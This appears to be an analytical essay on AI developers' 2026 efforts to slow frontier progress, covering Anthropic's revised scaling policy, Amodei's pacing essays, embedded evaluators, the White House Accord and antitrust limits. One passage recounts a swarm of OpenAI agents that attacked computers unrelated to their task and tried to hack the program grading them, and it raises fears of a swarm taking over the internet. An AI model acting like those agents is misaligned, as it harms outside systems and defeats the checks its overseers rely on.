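Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of its main rivals agreed the same day. Until then, the most specific promises to hold back had come from individual companies. Anthropic made the best known of these in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026 because it feared that its rivals would not hold back too.

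### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the clause under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. That promise did not depend on what anyone else did. An October 2024 revision kept the promise but let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

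On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise, saying in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it faced a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

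A simple calculation shows how this could be true. Suppose five developers are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if the most careful one wins and 30 per cent if any of the others does, so the overall risk is 26 per cent. If the careful developer drops out and the others behave as before, the risk rises to 30 per cent. But this assumes that the company is right that it is safer than its rivals. It also assumes that the rivals won't take more care with one fewer competitor, although teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more care when there are fewer of them. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from delaying superintelligence.

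Two days after Anthropic dropped the promise, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, which could have cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic was still willing to risk that money for limits its rivals might not share. It probably treated the two cases differently because of what it thought acting alone would achieve. Refusing the Pentagon kept Claude out of uses Anthropic objected to, whatever other suppliers did, but the company now believed that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

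Anthropic did not abandon the idea of delay altogether. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
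| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These are reasonable promises for a company in a stag hunt. But developers seem most likely to face a situation in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unproven safeguards, and there Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. The standard of proof is also high. If Anthropic had four relevant rivals and was 80 per cent sure of each, judging them independently, it would be only 41 per cent sure of them all. Two companies with this policy could both keep racing while each waited for evidence from the other, and neither would be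 breaking its word.

The change made some people trust Anthropic less. Analysts at GovAI, a research organisation, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first reacted rather negatively, though they stress that the company was not lowering any existing safeguard. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. Rivals have now seen Anthropic withdraw an explicit promise, which may make them less willing to rely on its next one.

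### A call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

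In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a pause, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believed that one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment. He wanted companies to keep training better models but take long enough over each to make it safe, with outsiders confirming that they had.

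His plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, but without them no company could check whether the others were keeping to a limit.

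Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, backed the call that day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, but this went little further than his statement in January that he would favour a pause if everyone else agreed to one. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators employee-level access.

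It is hard to know how much these endorsements reveal. In a prisoner's dilemma, every player wants the others to hold back, including a player who intends to race. The same is true in many stag hunts. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in such a game will encourage the other to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves, so the encouragement is not evidence of their plans. A company gives better evidence by doing something it would avoid if it meant to race, such as letting outsiders watch its training runs.

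### Who gains from a slower pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. In Karpf's view, the company was winning the race by September and wanted governments to make its competitors do the testing and auditing it already did. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf suggests that Amodei could have delayed the sale if he was as worried as he said.

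Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its design. If all companies slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and no longer risks being overtaken. If only the most advanced company has to slow down, as in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the others catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "commercial advantage" or the American lead, which sounds more like a proportional slowdown. A company in third place might sensibly refuse that, even if its managers were as frightened as Amodei.

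Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is more damaging. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the law requires banks to accept those supervisors, and the government backs them. A company that invites evaluators can also disinvite them. The evaluators may also be poorly paid by the industry's standards. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work to apply for one eventually. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts for a client that paid it well.

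Evaluators may still be useful. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports the argument. Even a weak evaluator inside a company may well notice more than a strong one who sees only what the company releases.

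### The White House Accord

Amodei wanted governments to make the first step compulsory. On 29 September President Trump instead gathered industry leaders at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

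The Accord brought in Meta and Nvidia and set a public standard that others could hold every signatory to. It also vaguely mentions possible future laws. But the companies face no stated penalty for ignoring it, and the administration did not want them to slow down. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president championed working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which left little for the government to do.

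On the same day, OpenAI announced a range of products meant to make AI more independent, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay looks like the gesture Karpf had wanted from Anthropic. It probably did not slow OpenAI's research much, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

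### Why companies cannot simply agree

Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever their benefits. If rival labs agreed not to release models above a certain capability before a certain date, customers would get weaker products than they would have under competition, and a court might well see this as restricting output.

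Safety is not a reliable defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. Their alleged purpose was the opposite of a safety pact's, but the method was similar, since each company would have been sure that no rival would move first.

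The penalties are large enough to matter even to AI companies. Customers who win an antitrust case recover three times their losses, and each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for the whole amount. The law lowers only R, the payoff for holding back together, because it does not punish a company that holds back alone or one that races. In the stag hunt with T = 2.5, R = 3, P = 0.5 and S = 0, a company does better by holding back only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. An expected legal cost of 0.25 raises that threshold to 67 per cent, and a cost above 0.5 turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

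Antitrust law leaves companies some room to act. A company that slows down independently breaks no antitrust law, even if it hopes that others will follow, so Anthropic could admit evaluators without asking anyone. Courts tend to weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against their harms, which makes a common safety test much easier to defend than an agreed limit on the speed of development. Companies may also ask the government to restrict them all. Directly inviting rivals to slow down is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to tell its main rival how they could end a price war.

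Government permission would help only if it took the right form. The Justice Department can say in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but this does not stop customers or state governments from suing. Informal encouragement offers even less protection, so signing a pact to slow AI development at the White House would not by itself make the pact lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected the defence of oil companies that had raised prices with the apparent approval of federal officials, because Congress had not authorised those officials to grant immunity.

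A statute could solve the antitrust problem. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve some voluntary agreements and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to slow production would stretch its purpose considerably, so Congress would probably need to write a new exemption. Congress could also limit the pace of AI development by law, and the companies would then need no agreement with each other. An American exemption would not bind competition authorities in Europe, where the same companies sell their models.

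### What the companies did next

Anthropic acted on its own promise fairly quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) put the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. In mid-October it began giving a METR team employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were in Anthropic's offices by 20 October, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

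Karpf's worry about independence applies more to Accenture than to METR, because Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, including Claude. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they assess. It also concedes that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation, what evaluators should be able to see, or how they should report their findings.

OpenAI took longer and did less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. If he is right, the Accord may have done some harm by giving OpenAI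 an easier standard to meet than the pledge Altman had made two weeks before the Accord.

Both companies went on releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI scored it 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since September 2024 the best score had risen by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take a little over four months. Epoch reported that the new model beat the earlier trend. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

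These scores are weak evidence that the companies broke their promise to slow down. The companies had probably done much of the work on both models before 12 September, and Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast". Suppose AI would otherwise have advanced at three times its old rate, and the companies held it to twice that rate. They would have slowed progress by a third, yet it would still have been faster than before. But the scores would look much the same if the companies had not slowed down at all. Outsiders can tell whether a company is moving too fast only if someone has set a limit on the pace.

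The clearest pauses in training were partial and followed the summer's break-outs, before Amodei's call. They are poor evidence that either company would hold back a model that seemed to be working.

In November Amodei moved from recommending company action to proposing a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for the law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and more general pacing of the frontier. He said Anthropic had already taken voluntary first steps towards these. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

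Some of Amodei's proposals would be awkward for a company that wanted only to protect its position. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with it. These are real concessions, but they do not fully answer Karpf, because a rule that costs Anthropic money can cost its rivals more.

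### Recruits as a source of pressure

In his second essay, Amodei also describes one way social pressure already works on AI companies. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he wrote, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It is a mild sanction of the kind employees can impose, and it may work because a rival hears about the practice from people it wanted to hire.

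Amodei gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors. Mowshowitz finds the mechanism plausible but suspects some candidates mention a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the other company a false idea of what recruits care about.

A more serious limitation is that this pressure spreads practices that companies can adopt while continuing to race. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because competitors copy the leader's speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's safety woefully inadequate. To slow development, job candidates would have to turn down every company that exceeded some agreed pace, including Anthropic.

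### What a joint slowdown would still need

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can coordinate their pace if they expect to gain from it and can quickly see when a rival speeds up. The American companies have made some progress towards both conditions. Their leaders have publicly accepted that development could be too fast, which few of them would have said in 2023. In December, Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving. But the firms in the model also know where the safety threshold is, while Euronews reported that Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how to measure the speed of improvement and when to slow down.

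Evaluators make a developer's progress more visible, but mostly to themselves. Anthropic says it cannot publish commercially sensitive information about computing power and training, which a rival would need to judge its pace. Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could in principle tell each that the other was keeping to a limit without revealing how. Using an intermediary might also reduce the antitrust risk, since courts can treat exchanges of plans between competitors as evidence of collusion. The role would place a heavy burden on METR, a small nonprofit that works inside each company with that company's permission.

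Punishment is the weakest part of the companies' attempt to slow down together. They can respond to a defection by speeding up again, and under the right conditions that threat is enough to keep a pause going. But they have not agreed on a speed, so it is not yet clear what would count as a defection. The other penalty is public embarrassment. Mowshowitz publicly accused OpenAI of retreating from Altman's pledge, and there is no sign that the company has lost staff, customers or money as a result. If OpenAI can fall short on evaluators with so little penalty, its rivals have little reason to expect a larger one for exceeding a speed limit.

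An agreement would also need to include enough developers. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The White House Accord includes Google and Meta but no Chinese developer.

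Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its controls on exports of advanced chips. He thinks the United States can be cautious if it has a lead. Chinese officials could see this as a proposal to keep China permanently in second place, and that fear would give them a reason to want more than a promise. A deal is still possible, because China would also suffer if an American company lost control of its AI.

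So far the two governments have discussed the consequences of AI more than its speed. In September they announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account stressed keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. An incident channel could still help with pacing, because a government that learns of its rival's accidents may be more confident that the rival sees the danger too.
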